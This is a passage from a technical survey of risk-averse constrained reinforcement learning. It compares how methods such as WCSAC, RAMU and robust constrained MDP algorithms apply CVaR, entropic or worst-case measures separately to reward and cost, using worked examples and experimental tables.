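Combining the objective and the constraint into one sum requires the same risk measure for both. If the objective used the mean and the constraint used CVaR, no single measure would apply to the sum, except by using the weaker one for both. Even a shared measure gives only a lower bound, which is optimistic for a cost. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy derived from $V$ attains the bound or respects the limits.

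Ahmadi and colleagues also object that earlier methods with a mean objective and a CVaR constraint had to assume that some policy satisfies the constraint. This is a weak reason to use the same measure for both, because whether such a policy exists depends on the constraint's limit and measure, not on the objective's measure.

They tested the method on a simulated rover that crosses a grid with obstacles on a quarter of its cells. Hitting an obstacle costs 10, and each move uses 2 units of fuel. During testing, some obstacles shifted to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.2. The table gives the share of 100 simulated runs that had a collision. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) is a coherent upper bound on CVaR, and both use $q=0.15$.

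| Measure on objective and constraint | 10×10 grid | 15×15 grid | 20×20 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9% | 18% | 21% |
| CVaR | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| EVaR | 0% | 0% | 2% |

In two of these grids, the fuel constraint cannot affect the result. With a discount factor of 0.95, even an endless run has a discounted fuel total of at most $2/(1-0.95)=40$, and the budgets were 50 for the smallest grid and 200 for the largest. The drop in collisions there comes entirely from caution about the objective, so it does not support applying the same caution to fuel. In this problem the danger lies in the objective, as it did for the ambulance service whose "reward" was patients reached in time.

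### Mean reward and tail cost

When the risk of concern is in the cost, a common design uses the mean for the reward and applies CVaR only to the cost. *WCSAC* (Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach and extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions.

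In the motivating example, a policy has a mean cost of 1.8, below the limit of 1.95, but 81% of its runs exceed that limit.

WCSAC's cost critic has two neural networks, one for the mean $Q_C(s,a)$ of the future cost and one for its variance $V_C(s,a)$, and it treats the distribution as normal. The mean network learns in the usual way, from the immediate cost plus the discounted mean at the next state. The target for the variance, after simplification, is

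$$\gamma^2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V_C(s',a')]+\mathrm{Var}[Q_C(s',a')]\bigr),$$

which adds the uncertainty that remains after the next step to the uncertainty about where that step leads. Training minimises the squared error in the mean plus the squared error in the standard deviation. For a normal distribution CVaR has a closed form:

$$\Gamma_q(s,a)=Q_C(s,a)+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(q))}{q}\sqrt{V_C(s,a)},$$

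where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The factor in front of the standard deviation is 0.19 at $q=0.9$, 0.80 at $q=0.5$ and 1.75 at $q=0.1$.

The policy then favours actions with a high $Q_R-\lambda\Gamma_q$, and the multiplier rises whenever $\Gamma_q$, averaged over stored experience, exceeds the limit. Yang and colleagues define a safe policy as one with $\Gamma_q\le d$ at every step it takes. The multiplier update enforces a weaker condition, because averaging lets a low value in one state offset a high value in another.

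The agents trained in Safety Gym with a cost of 1 for every step in a hazardous area and a cost limit of 15. The table shows 300 test runs from three random seeds in the simpler of two environments, where the goal and the hazard stay in place. SAC does not use this limit, while Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and SAC-Lagrangian apply it to the mean cost.

| Agent | Mean return | Mean cost | Cost CVaR, $q=0.5$ | Cost CVaR, $q=0.1$ |
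|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, $q=0.9$ | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, $q=0.5$ | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, $q=0.1$ | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian keeps its mean cost within the limit, but its worst tenth of runs has a far higher mean cost than the worst tenth for the unconstrained agent. That tenth averages 141.8, so it contributes 14.2 to the overall mean, which is almost all of it. There are only 30 runs, so one badly trained agent could account for much of the tail.

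The three WCSAC rows differ only in the risk level on the cost, and the return falls from 0.56 to −0.43 as that level tightens. Caution about the cost alone can therefore greatly reduce the return, and a method that tightened both levels at once could not isolate this effect. Comparisons with the other agents are harder to interpret. WCSAC at $q=0.9$ has a higher return and a lower cost than SAC-Lagrangian, although every policy that satisfies its constraint also satisfies SAC-Lagrangian's. With exact optimisation, the stricter constraint could not have produced a higher return, so the difference must come from training.

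WCSAC also used little of its budget at the milder levels. At $q=0.5$ its CVaR was 3.6, against a limit of 15. The normal approximation may be part of the reason. Suppose 5% of runs have a cost of 36 and the rest have a cost of zero, so the mean is 1.8. The true CVaR is 3.6 at $q=0.5$ and 18 at $q=0.1$. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives 8.1 and 15.6, which makes the constraint too strict at $q=0.5$ and too lenient at $q=0.1$. When costs are skewed, the agent's effective risk level therefore differs somewhat from the $q$ that the designer sets.

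WCSAC is risk-neutral toward reward only with respect to randomness in outcomes. It trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimation, but it estimates the mean cost with a single network. It is therefore cautious about estimation error in the reward and about randomness in the cost. Yang and colleagues suggested using a distributional critic for the reward and studying the trade-off between the reward and cost critics as future work.

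### Risk per step and a level for each objective

Lee and colleagues offer a framework in which the designer can choose the mean or a risk measure for each objective separately. They apply the measure to single steps. Let $T$ be a random time that equals 0 with probability $1-\gamma$, with each later time $\gamma$ times as likely as the one before. The ordinary expected return is then $\mathbb{E}[R(s_T,a_T)]/(1-\gamma)$. Their risk-averse version replaces the expectation:

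$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\rho^+_q\bigl(R(s_T,a_T)\bigr).$$

At $q=1$ this is the ordinary return. As $q$ approaches 0, it depends only on the worst reward the policy can receive at any step. A disaster in the distant future then counts as much as one tomorrow, whereas discounting gives it almost no weight in the ordinary return.

A policy's risk can differ depending on whether it is measured per step or over the whole return. For example, in undiscounted runs of ten steps, one policy might have a cost of 1 on exactly one step of every run, while another has a cost of 1 on all ten steps in a tenth of its runs and no cost in the rest. Under both policies, a tenth of all steps have a cost of 1, so the per-step CVaR at $q=0.1$ is 1, or 10 when scaled up to a whole run. The CVaR of the total cost is 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second. The first policy therefore meets a limit of 5 on the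 CVaR of the total, but neither policy meets the same limit on the scaled per-step CVaR.

At equal $q$, the per-step score of a cost is never lower than the CVaR of its total. The worst tenth of runs contains a tenth of all steps, but the per-step measure uses the worst tenth of steps from all runs, whose costs are at least as high. A per-step constraint therefore also protects against disastrous runs, but it rules out some policies whose small costs are regular and predictable. The per-step measure is also the more pessimistic of the two when applied to the reward.

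To optimise this score with an existing algorithm, Lee and colleagues modify the reward. For CVaR and a fixed number $t_i$, the modified reward of objective $i$ is

$$\tilde R_i(s,a,t_i)=t_i-\frac{1}{q_i}\bigl(t_i-R_i(s,a)\bigr)^+,$$

and the highest mean over all $t_i$ is the CVaR. (A cost enters as a negative reward.) Suppose the reward is 10 on nine steps out of ten and 2 on the other, with $q=0.2$. At $t=10$ the modified reward is 10 on a good step and $10-5\times 8=-30$ on a bad one. Its mean is 6, which is also the average of the worst fifth of steps, half of them at 2 and half at 10.

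Constraint $i$ requires a score of at least $b_i$. Any $t_i$ gives an underestimate of the CVaR, so if a policy passes with some $t_i$, it passes the true constraint. Lee and colleagues can therefore choose all the $t_i$ together with the policy, and arrive at

$$\max_{t}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^\infty\gamma^k\Bigl(\tilde R_0+\sum_i\lambda_i\tilde R_i\Bigr)\right]-\sum_i\lambda_i b_i.$$

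They call this a partial Lagrangian relaxation because it swaps only the order of optimization over the policy and the multipliers, leaving the maximum over $t$ outside. Combining the objectives forced Ahmadi and colleagues to use a single risk measure, but here the levels $q_i$ can differ because each objective becomes an ordinary expectation before the terms are added.

For fixed $t$, the inner problem is an ordinary constrained problem with bounded rewards, so the result of Paternain and colleagues rules out a duality gap if some policy strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition). For the relaxation to be exact, Lee and colleagues assume that Slater's condition holds for every $t$ in a convex, compact set that contains the best $t$ and at least one other point.

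This can fail for a poorly chosen $t$. A policy that earns exactly 5 on every step has a CVaR of 5 and meets a per-step floor of 4. With $q=0.2$ and $t=10$, its modified reward is $10-25=-15$. If no other policy does better, no policy appears to satisfy the constraint at that $t$, and the multiplier keeps growing. Lee and colleagues do not know the suitable set in practice, so they start from a reasonable guess and search. The answer is only approximate without their assumption, and even with it, a neural network that represents policies only up to an error $\varepsilon$ leaves a gap proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

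The algorithm of Lee and colleagues runs an existing solver in a loop. Their experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that keeps each change to the policy small. In each round, PPO first improves the policy for the current modified reward while $t$ and $\lambda$ stay fixed. The algorithm then collects a batch of runs with the new policy and uses them to take one gradient step down in $\lambda$ and one up in $t$. Lee and colleagues prove convergence to a point near which the gradient is almost zero, which may not be the global optimum. The bound on the number of rounds grows as $1/\epsilon^6$ in the accuracy $\epsilon$, or as $1/\epsilon^8$ with noisy gradients, and the analysis assumes a nearly optimal policy in every round.

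Their experiments keep the reward at its mean and use CVaR at $q=0.3$ for the constraint. They added random noise to the actions, because the simulator would otherwise have given the same outcome every time. In four navigation tasks they compared the result with unconstrained PPO over the last ten evaluation runs:

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, CVaR constraint | Reward, PPO | Reward, CVaR constraint |
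|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constraint clearly works, but these results don't show the effect of the conservatism level. The cost of a step is 0 or 1, and the limit is 0. A cost that is never negative has a mean or CVaR of 0 only if it is always 0. Every $q$ therefore gives the same constraint in principle, and the lost reward comes from forbidding violations altogether. The higher reward in Push must be a training effect, since a constraint cannot improve the exact optimum.

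Four locomotion tasks are more informative because the limit applies to a speed that varies continuously. Lee and colleagues set the limit at half the top speed of an unconstrained agent. After 5 to 18 million training steps, $t$ settled (up to its sign) at the speed that the agent exceeds 30% of the time, as the theory predicts for $q=0.3$. They chose 0.3 as a compromise between controlling risk and keeping the problem solvable. They did not compare the risk constraint with a constraint on mean speed or try a risk-averse reward, so the experiments don't measure the benefit of using separate levels of risk aversion for reward and cost, which the framework permits.

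### When the risk of the whole run counts

Applying a nonlinear risk measure to a whole run undermines the standard method. Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, study this case with the entropic measure. Their agent maximises the mean reward over runs of $H$ steps, subject to

$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\theta G}\bigr]\ge B,$$

where $G$ is the run's total of a second signal, the utility, which should be high. The reward is risk-neutral and the constraint is risk-averse.

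If the constraint is on the mean utility, the agent can add $\lambda$ times the utility to the reward at each step and solve one ordinary problem by working backwards from the last step. This method fails with the entropic constraint because future reward is measured by its average and future utility by the logarithm of an average exponential, so no single number per state summarises both.

The best action can even depend on the past. If the entropic measure were the only objective, past utility would not matter, because it multiplies $e^{-\theta G}$ by the same factor whatever the agent does next. That factor matters when the agent must also weigh reward. At $\theta=1$, an agent that has already collected a utility of 2 has a factor of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. A given change in future utility then affects the exponential about a seventh as much as at the start, so the agent can give more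 weight to reward. Ghosh and Moharrami give an example in which no policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. The usual proof of strong duality also fails, because it relies on scores that are linear in how often the policy visits each state and action.

Their remedy is to add a budget to the state. They rewrite the entropic measure as an optimized certainty equivalent,

$$\max_\tau\bigl\{\tau+\mathbb{E}[u(G-\tau)]\bigr\},\qquad u(x)=\frac{1-e^{-\theta x}}{\theta}.$$

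The budget starts at $\tau$ and falls by the utility that the agent receives at each step. At the end of the run it equals $\tau-G$, and $u$ depends only on this value. The nonlinear part is now a single term at the final step, so for fixed $\tau$ and $\lambda$ the agent can again work backwards over pairs of state and budget.

Strong duality is still unproven because the choice of $\tau$ keeps the problem non-convex. The multiplier may grow without bound, so Ghosh and Moharrami cap it at a chosen value after each update. They also assume that some policy based on the current state and budget solves the problem.

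Under these conditions, Ghosh and Moharrami bound the total regret, which is the reward lost relative to the best permissible policy, and the total constraint violation over $K$ training episodes. With high probability, both grow at most in proportion to $K^{3/4}$. The bounds on the averages per episode therefore shrink as $K^{-1/4}$, and halving them takes 16 times as many episodes. For constraints on the mean, they cite bounds of order $\sqrt{K}$, where halving the average takes only four times as many episodes. Their own bounds also contain the factor $(e^{\theta H}-1)/\theta$, which for episodes of ten steps is 17 at $\theta=0.1$ and about 22,000 at $\theta=1$. These are upper limits, so actual learning may be much faster, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the agent becomes more risk-averse.

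Applying an entropic risk measure to the reward as well would require tracking the reward collected so far, in addition to the budget for the utility. Using the same $\theta$ for both would not remove the need to track either quantity, because the two exponentials stay separate. The convenience that Ahmadi and colleagues gained from a shared measure does not extend to risk measured on whole runs.

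The other two designs avoid the budget by defining the problem differently. The modified reward of Lee and colleagues depends only on the current step. WCSAC limits only the cost still to come, so an agent that has already used 14 of its 15 units faces the same limit on the rest of the run as one that has used none.

Spectral constraints also require a running total of cost. A spectral measure is a weighted mixture of CVaRs, each with its own threshold $\nu$. For the driving policy that costs 10, 30 or 100, an equal mixture of the mean and the CVaR at $q=0.1$ is $(17.5+65)/2=41.25$ and requires only one threshold. The Wang transform puts weight on all quantiles, so it requires a whole curve of thresholds. But every threshold applies to the same total cost, so the state grows by one number regardless of how many CVaRs the mixture contains.

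Once the thresholds are fixed, these constraints fit the form that Moghimi and Ávila Pires use in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, where a function $g$ of the totals must have a mean of at most zero. A CVaR limit on a total cost $Z$ corresponds to

$$g=\nu+\frac{(Z-\nu)^+}{q}-d.$$

Their driving experiment penalised the cost above the budget, which is the middle term of this formula without the $1/q$. Limiting that excess limits CVaR at many levels of $q$ at once. If the mean excess over a budget of 25 is 0.1, the CVaR is at most $25+0.1/0.1=26$ at $q=0.1$ and at most 35 at $q=0.01$. The designer can therefore limit the tail of the cost without choosing a single $q$ for it or changing the reward.

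### Pessimism about reward that raised reward

Nothing in these designs is a reason to make the reward objective risk-averse when the designer wants a high mean reward. The main experimental evidence for doing so comes from Markowitz and colleagues, whose 2022 algorithm gives the worst runs in a batch more weight in the policy update.

The experiments used two simulated robots, Point and Car, on three Safety Gym tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) at the difficulty level with the most obstacles. Each batch had 30 complete runs, and each setting had five random seeds. The weights come from the Wang transform with $\eta=0.5$ and are proportional to 1.68 for a run at the tenth percentile of the batch, 0.88 at the median and 0.46 at the ninetieth. A run at the tenth percentile thus counts 3.6 times as much as one at the ninetieth, but every run contributes. CVaR at $q=0.1$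 would use only the worst three of the 30 runs.

In the constrained experiments, Markowitz and colleagues set the limit on mean cost at half of what an agent unaware of the cost would accumulate. Their method earned more reward at this cost than three risk-neutral algorithms, two based on a standard Lagrangian method and a third called FOCOPS. The paper presents these results as training curves, which show the consistency of the gain across the six environments more clearly than its size.

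Markowitz and colleagues explain this partly by better exploration. Ordinary training gradually makes the policy less random. The extra weight on bad runs slows this down, so the agent is less likely to settle early on a mediocre policy. But FOCOPS policies stayed even more random and earned less reward. Markowitz and colleagues take this as a sign that exploration is not the only cause and that the focus on failures probably matters too.

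The experiment does not isolate the effect of caution about the reward. The weight of a run multiplies its whole contribution to the update, including the cost term, so the agent also learns more from the costs of its bad runs. Markowitz and colleagues also limit the size of each policy change with a different formula from PPO's. They found that theirs consistently performed better, so the formula may explain some of the lead over the PPO-based method.

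A test without constraints, which ran the paper's own algorithm with neutral, pessimistic and optimistic weights and with weights modelled on human decision-making, comes closer to isolating the effect of the weighting. The pessimistic version had the highest total reward and the lowest cost, but the weighting again applied to reward and cost together.

The benefit also depends on how strong the pessimism is. Without constraints, $\eta=0.5$ beat standard PPO and a related algorithm on both total reward and cost in five of six environments, and the sixth needed the milder $\eta=0.25$. With constraints, a higher $\eta$ brought the cost to its target sooner but eventually reduced the reward. Markowitz and colleagues advise starting at 0.5 and lowering $\eta$ towards zero if needed, which amounts to tuning the level for its effect on training rather than copying it from the cost constraint.

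## Caution about changed environments

Pessimism about the reward has a clearer purpose when the agent will work in a different environment from the one it trained in, because a policy that earns slightly less in training may earn more after deployment. Queeney and Benosman apply this reasoning to both reward and cost in their method, Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty (RAMU).

### One risk measure over many models

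With $\mu$ as the distribution over transition models, RAMU's reward critic satisfies

$$Q_R(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho^+_{p\sim\mu}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p,\ a'\sim\pi}\bigl[Q_R(s',a')\bigr]\Bigr),$$

and its cost critic satisfies the same equation with $C$ and $\rho$. Because $Q_R$ also appears on the right, the caution applies again at every later step, as in the nested measure of Ahmadi and colleagues.

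RAMU needs data from only one environment, because Queeney and Benosman alter the transitions the agent has recorded. They change a move from $s$ to $s'$ into a move from $s$ to $s+(s'-s)(1+x)$, where $x$ is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2 for each coordinate. For example, if a car rolled 10 centimetres, it would roll between 8 and 12 centimetres in the altered transition.

For each recorded transition, they draw five altered models and compute five targets. A target is the immediate reward or cost plus the discounted prediction for the altered next state. They sort the targets from worst to best, which means ascending order for rewards and descending order for costs, and give position $i$ the weight

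$$w_i=g\left(\tfrac{i}{5}\right)-g\left(\tfrac{i-1}{5}\right),$$

where $g$ is the distortion function. The Wang transform with $\eta=0.75$ gives weights of 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, while a risk-neutral agent would use 0.2 for each. The critics then learn to predict the weighted average.

The models are ranked separately for reward and cost, so the same model can have a large weight for one and a small weight for the other. Suppose there are five models and the car rolls a little further in each than in the one before, with reward targets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and cost targets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The model with the shortest roll has a weight of 0.46 for reward and 0.06 for cost. The reward critic's target is therefore weighted toward the models with shorter rolls, at 20.6 compared with a mean of 30, while the cost critic's target is weighted toward those with longer rolls, at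 3.9 compared with a mean of 3.

Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to a problem with an adversary. At every state and action, the adversary changes the models' probabilities to make the outcome as bad as possible, within limits that depend on the risk measure. Under CVaR at tail fraction $q$, it can multiply a model's probability by at most $1/q$. The agent can find the worst probabilities by sorting the targets, without a search. Queeney and Benosman chose the same risk measure for both objectives because they wanted robust performance and robust safety.

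### What the RAMU experiments vary

The experiments used five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged and a four-legged robot each walk and run. A run lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the cost budget is 100. Queeney and Benosman trained each method with five random seeds, then tested it after increasing or decreasing the pole's length or the torso's length or density. All methods used the CRPO algorithm, which improves the reward when the estimated cost is within the budget and otherwise reduces the cost. CRPO has no Lagrange multiplier, so a badly chosen initial multiplier cannot distort the comparison.

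The table shows how often the trained policies met the constraint across all tasks and test environments. Reward and cost are relative to standard training.

| Method | Constraint met | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, mean for both objectives | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, Wang transform for both | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, property varied in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
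| Domain randomisation, another property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The cautious version of RAMU earned more reward than standard training at half the cost, so using one level of caution for both reward and cost did not reduce reward here. But most of the safety improvement came from altering the transitions, rather than from being pessimistic about them. Averaging over the altered models without pessimism raised the share of safe policies by 23 percentage points, and adding pessimism through the Wang transform raised it by another 6.

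Domain randomisation had the highest reward, and it is risk-neutral. But it had an advantage, because it trained on the middle half of the range that the test covered. When it varied a different property in training, such as friction instead of torso length, almost all of the benefit disappeared.

Adversarial training comes closest in these experiments to applying caution to the cost alone. During training, an adversary controlled 5% of the actions and chose them to maximise the cost, regardless of the reward. The resulting policies were about as safe as those of cautious RAMU and earned slightly less reward. This comparison does not isolate the effect of caution about cost, because the adversary's actions also disrupt the agent's pursuit of reward and change the data it learns from.

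Queeney and Benosman never apply different risk measures to the reward and the cost, either in the main experiments or in the appendix. On the two running tasks, they varied the average size of the alterations between 5% and 20%, using the Wang transform for both objectives. Larger alterations made the policies safer but reduced their reward, and caution about either objective could have caused that reduction.

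Each task used the hardest version of the constraint under which a constrained agent could still earn as much reward as an unconstrained one, or nearly as much in the two running tasks. Safe agents therefore gave up little reward in the training environment. A moderate level of caution may be enough to satisfy such a constraint, which makes it less likely that using the same level for reward and cost is harmful.

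*RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for this kind of training, lists RAMU alongside SPiDR, an objective-specific method. SPiDR trains on randomised models and adds a penalty to safety outcomes when the models predict different next states.

### Adding caution about the reward

The experiment by Mankowitz and colleagues does separate the two objectives. In the results given earlier, agents that were cautious about both reward and cost had a higher return in changed environments than agents that were cautious only about cost, by 50 points with D4PG and 78 with DMPO. Pessimism explains only part of this difference.

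The agents act only in the original environment, but after each action the simulator also computes the next state in altered environments, such as one where the agent's body has shorter thighs. The uniform method builds its reward target from the lowest predicted value across the altered environments and its cost target from the highest. The cost-only method doesn't use the altered environments in its reward target. Switching from cost-only to uniform caution therefore makes two changes to the reward critic's training, because it introduces the altered environments and uses the worst case among them.

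Comparisons with the compromise version, which averages the reward over the variations, show the effect of each of these changes. With D4PG, taking the variations into account added 39 of the 50 points, and being pessimistic about them added the other 11, which is well within the reported spreads. The neutral average accounts for most of the benefit, as it does with RAMU.

There is some evidence that pessimism helps when the environment changes a lot. The averaging version fell behind on the largest variations, some of which lay far outside the training set. One robot trained with torso lengths between 0.30 and 0.34 and was tested on lengths between 0.42 and 0.57.

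These tasks also suit caution about the reward. Mankowitz and colleagues trained an ordinary constrained agent on ten tasks and then altered the environments. As the changes grew, the return fell and constraint violations increased. The researchers advise using the cost-only version when changes mainly affect the constraint, but tasks that show both effects cannot test that advice.

Caution about the cost was sometimes excessive. On a walking task with altered thigh lengths, both versions that were cautious about the cost ended far below the limit, even in a changed environment. The multiplier rises when the highest predicted cost across the variations exceeds the limit. Because the agent sees only single steps from the altered environments, not complete runs, it may not learn to satisfy the constraint there, in which case the multiplier stays positive. Any reward lost this way is due to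 the cost estimate, so less caution about the reward would not recover it.

### Two worst cases and one multiplier

An agent that combines a worst-case reward with a worst-case cost cannot add the two objectives together and search for one worst model of the sum, because reward and cost may have different worst models (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*).

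In the earlier example of two cars, suppose a policy earns a reward of 60 at a cost of 5 with the weak motor, and a reward of 90 at a cost of 15 with the worn brakes. At $\lambda=2$, the worst-case reward minus the weighted worst-case cost is $60-2\times 15=30$. If the agent instead combines reward and cost for each car before taking the worst case, the cars score $60-10=50$ and $90-30=60$, so the weak motor appears to be the worst case. Its cost of 5 is within a limit of 10, so the agent does not detect that the car with worn brakes exceeds the limit.

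Keeping the two worst cases separate can create a duality gap. The usual proof of strong duality fails because the worst-case model affects how often the policy visits each state and action, and that model changes with the policy and the objective.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two places, home and away. At home, the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave fails with probability $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75. When away, it always returns home at the next step. Each step at home gives a reward of 1. Each step away adds 1 to a second signal, whose discounted total must reach a required minimum.

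The worst $p$ is 0.25 for the reward, because the agent then leaves home most often, and 0.75 for the second signal, because most attempts then fail. Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a floor of 1, which is too high because no policy can guarantee more than 0.222. Their formulas give the following values for a floor of 0.1 and $\gamma=0.5$.

| Probability of trying to leave | Worst-case reward | Worst-case second signal | Lagrangian at $\lambda=27/11$ |
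|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The best policy that meets the floor tries to leave 42% of the time, but no multiplier makes the agent prefer it. With a multiplier below $27/11$, the agent does best by always staying. Above $27/11$ it does best by always trying to leave, and at $27/11$ the two tie. The gap is 0.027, less than 2% of the reward. Ma and colleagues add that a gap does not prove that a Lagrangian method must fail to converge.

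The gap also depends on which policies the designer allows. Suppose the agent chooses at random, at the start of each run, either to always try to leave (45%) or to always stay (55%). Its worst-case reward is then 1.755, and it meets the floor exactly. Ma and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that strong duality holds for a different class of policies. Ganguly and colleagues describe that class as a random choice among learned policies.

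The gap remains when the agent is cautious about only one objective. If the agent computes the reward at $p=0.5$ and keeps the worst case for the second signal, the best single policy achieves 1.810, while the Lagrangian method computes a value of 1.820. In this example, the two values agree only if both objectives use the same $p$.

The term "strong duality" has another meaning in this field. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a theoretical introduction, uses it to mean that the value is the same whether the policy or the adversary chooses first. Strong duality in this sense holds for each of the example's two objectives separately, even though the Lagrangian has a duality gap.

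### Guarantees without a multiplier

Both groups avoid the gap by not using an adjustable multiplier. Ma and colleagues' algorithm addresses one problem at a time. If the policy violates a constraint in the worst case, the update reduces that violation. If the policy satisfies all constraints but earns less than the best acceptable policy so far, the update improves the reward. Otherwise, the algorithm saves the policy as the new best.

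After $T$ updates, the expected loss of worst-case reward is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest difference between any two models in the set. The permitted constraint violation includes a similar term. Neither term disappears with more training, so the guarantee is weakest for the large sets that a very cautious designer would choose. Ma and colleagues left out the dependence on $c$ in an earlier version and corrected this after a discussion during peer review.

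Ganguly and colleagues treat the objective as a cost $J_0$ to minimise and solve

$$\min_\pi\ \max\left\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{M},\ \max_i\bigl(J_i(\pi)-d_i\bigr)\right\},$$

where every $J$ is a worst-case score and $M$ is a large constant. When the policy meets all limits, the second term is zero or negative and the agent reduces $J_0$. When it clearly exceeds a limit, that violation is the larger term and the agent reduces it first.

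The guarantee is stronger if the designer knows a margin $\xi$ by which the best policy stays below every limit. The algorithm then finds a policy that violates no limit and is within $\epsilon$ of the best, after on the order of $1/(\xi^2\epsilon^2)$ updates. If the margin is unknown, the policy may exceed a limit by up to $\epsilon$, and the number of updates grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. In four small environments, the algorithm ran about two to six times as fast as an earlier method that used a binary search over target values for the objective.

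Both guarantees assume that the agent can compute the worst-case score of each objective accurately. The algorithms compute these scores separately, so the update rules would also work with a larger set of models for the cost than for the reward. However, both papers analyse only the case where the cost and the reward share the same set.

### Which risk measures allow step-by-step calculation

The worst case is an extreme choice of risk measure, and a designer may prefer a milder one, such as CVaR over the possible models. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study an agent that applies a risk measure to the distribution of a policy's expected returns across the possible transition models. They determine which risk measures are compatible with dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of a state's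 value from the values of the next states.

The answer depends on whether the model stays fixed for the whole run or is redrawn at each step. In one example, an agent earns 1 per step and then continues with probability $X$, where $X$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.5. If $X$ is redrawn at each step, the expected return $V$ satisfies $V=1+0.5\times0.5\,V$, so it is 1.333. If $X$ stays fixed, the mean return is 1.386, because an agent that continues once probably has a high $X$ and will probably continue again. Putting 1.386 into the right-hand side of the equation gives 1.347, so even the mean is incompatible with dynamic programming when $X$ is fixed.

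Benyamine and colleagues consider measures that depend only on the distribution of the return and never fall when the return improves in every case. If one model applies throughout, only the worst case and the best case are compatible. If a new model is drawn at each step, the mean is compatible too. CVaR fails because dynamic programming requires the risk of a sum of independent amounts to equal the sum of their risks. In the earlier example of two independent steps, each step had a CVaR of 10, but their total had a CVaR of 11 rather than 20. The entropic measure fails because it does not scale with the return.

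They do not consider constraints, but the result limits which measures each critic can use. A designer can combine the mean reward with the worst-case cost if nature draws a new model at each step. Intermediate levels require a different approach, such as adding a budget to the state, as Ghosh and Moharrami did.

RAMU instead nests a distortion risk measure, which Benyamine and colleagues mention as a way to keep dynamic programming. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2025) also nests one, applying it at each step to the worst distribution within a chosen distance of a reference distribution. This method has one level of caution for outcome randomness and another for model uncertainty, but the paper tests it on investment decisions without constraints.

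The disadvantage of nesting is that the score no longer depends only on the distribution of the total. The two-step cost scores 20, but a single-step cost with the same total distribution would score 11.

As a result, a shared setting can imply very different caution toward reward and cost. Suppose the uncertainty about the reward comes from 100 independent, normally distributed steps, each with a standard deviation of 1, without discounting. The total then has a standard deviation of 10. At $\eta=0.75$, the nested Wang transform subtracts 0.75 at each step, or 75 in total, which is 7.5 standard deviations. If the uncertainty about the cost also has a standard deviation of 10 but arises in a single step, the same $\eta$ adds only 7.5 to the cost, or 0.75 standard deviations. To be equally cautious about the reward, the designer would have to lower its $\eta$ to 0.075.

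## Separate uncertainty penalties for reward and cost estimates

Even in an environment that never changes, an agent relies on its critics, and training biases their estimates. An agent that maximises estimated reward favours actions whose reward estimates are too high, as the earlier example of ten equal actions showed. When the multiplier $\lambda$ is above zero, the agent is also trained to lower estimated cost, so it favours actions whose cost estimates are too low.

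The multiplier determines how the error divides between the two. Suppose ten actions have the same true reward and the same true cost. The critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 for the reward and 5 for the cost. An agent that picks the action with the highest $Q_R-\lambda Q_C$ then makes these average errors:

| $\lambda$ | Reward too high by | Cost too low by |
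|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Since $\lambda$ changes during training, no fixed pair of penalties, equal or unequal, corrects both errors throughout.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the error in cost estimates by training SAC-Lagrangian, running its current policy for 100 test episodes at a time, and comparing the average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. The predictions were far too low, and the policy often exceeded its cost limit. As with rewards, the error spreads from state to state. It is worse in off-policy methods such as SAC, which learn from stored experience and must estimate costs for actions that this experience covers poorly.

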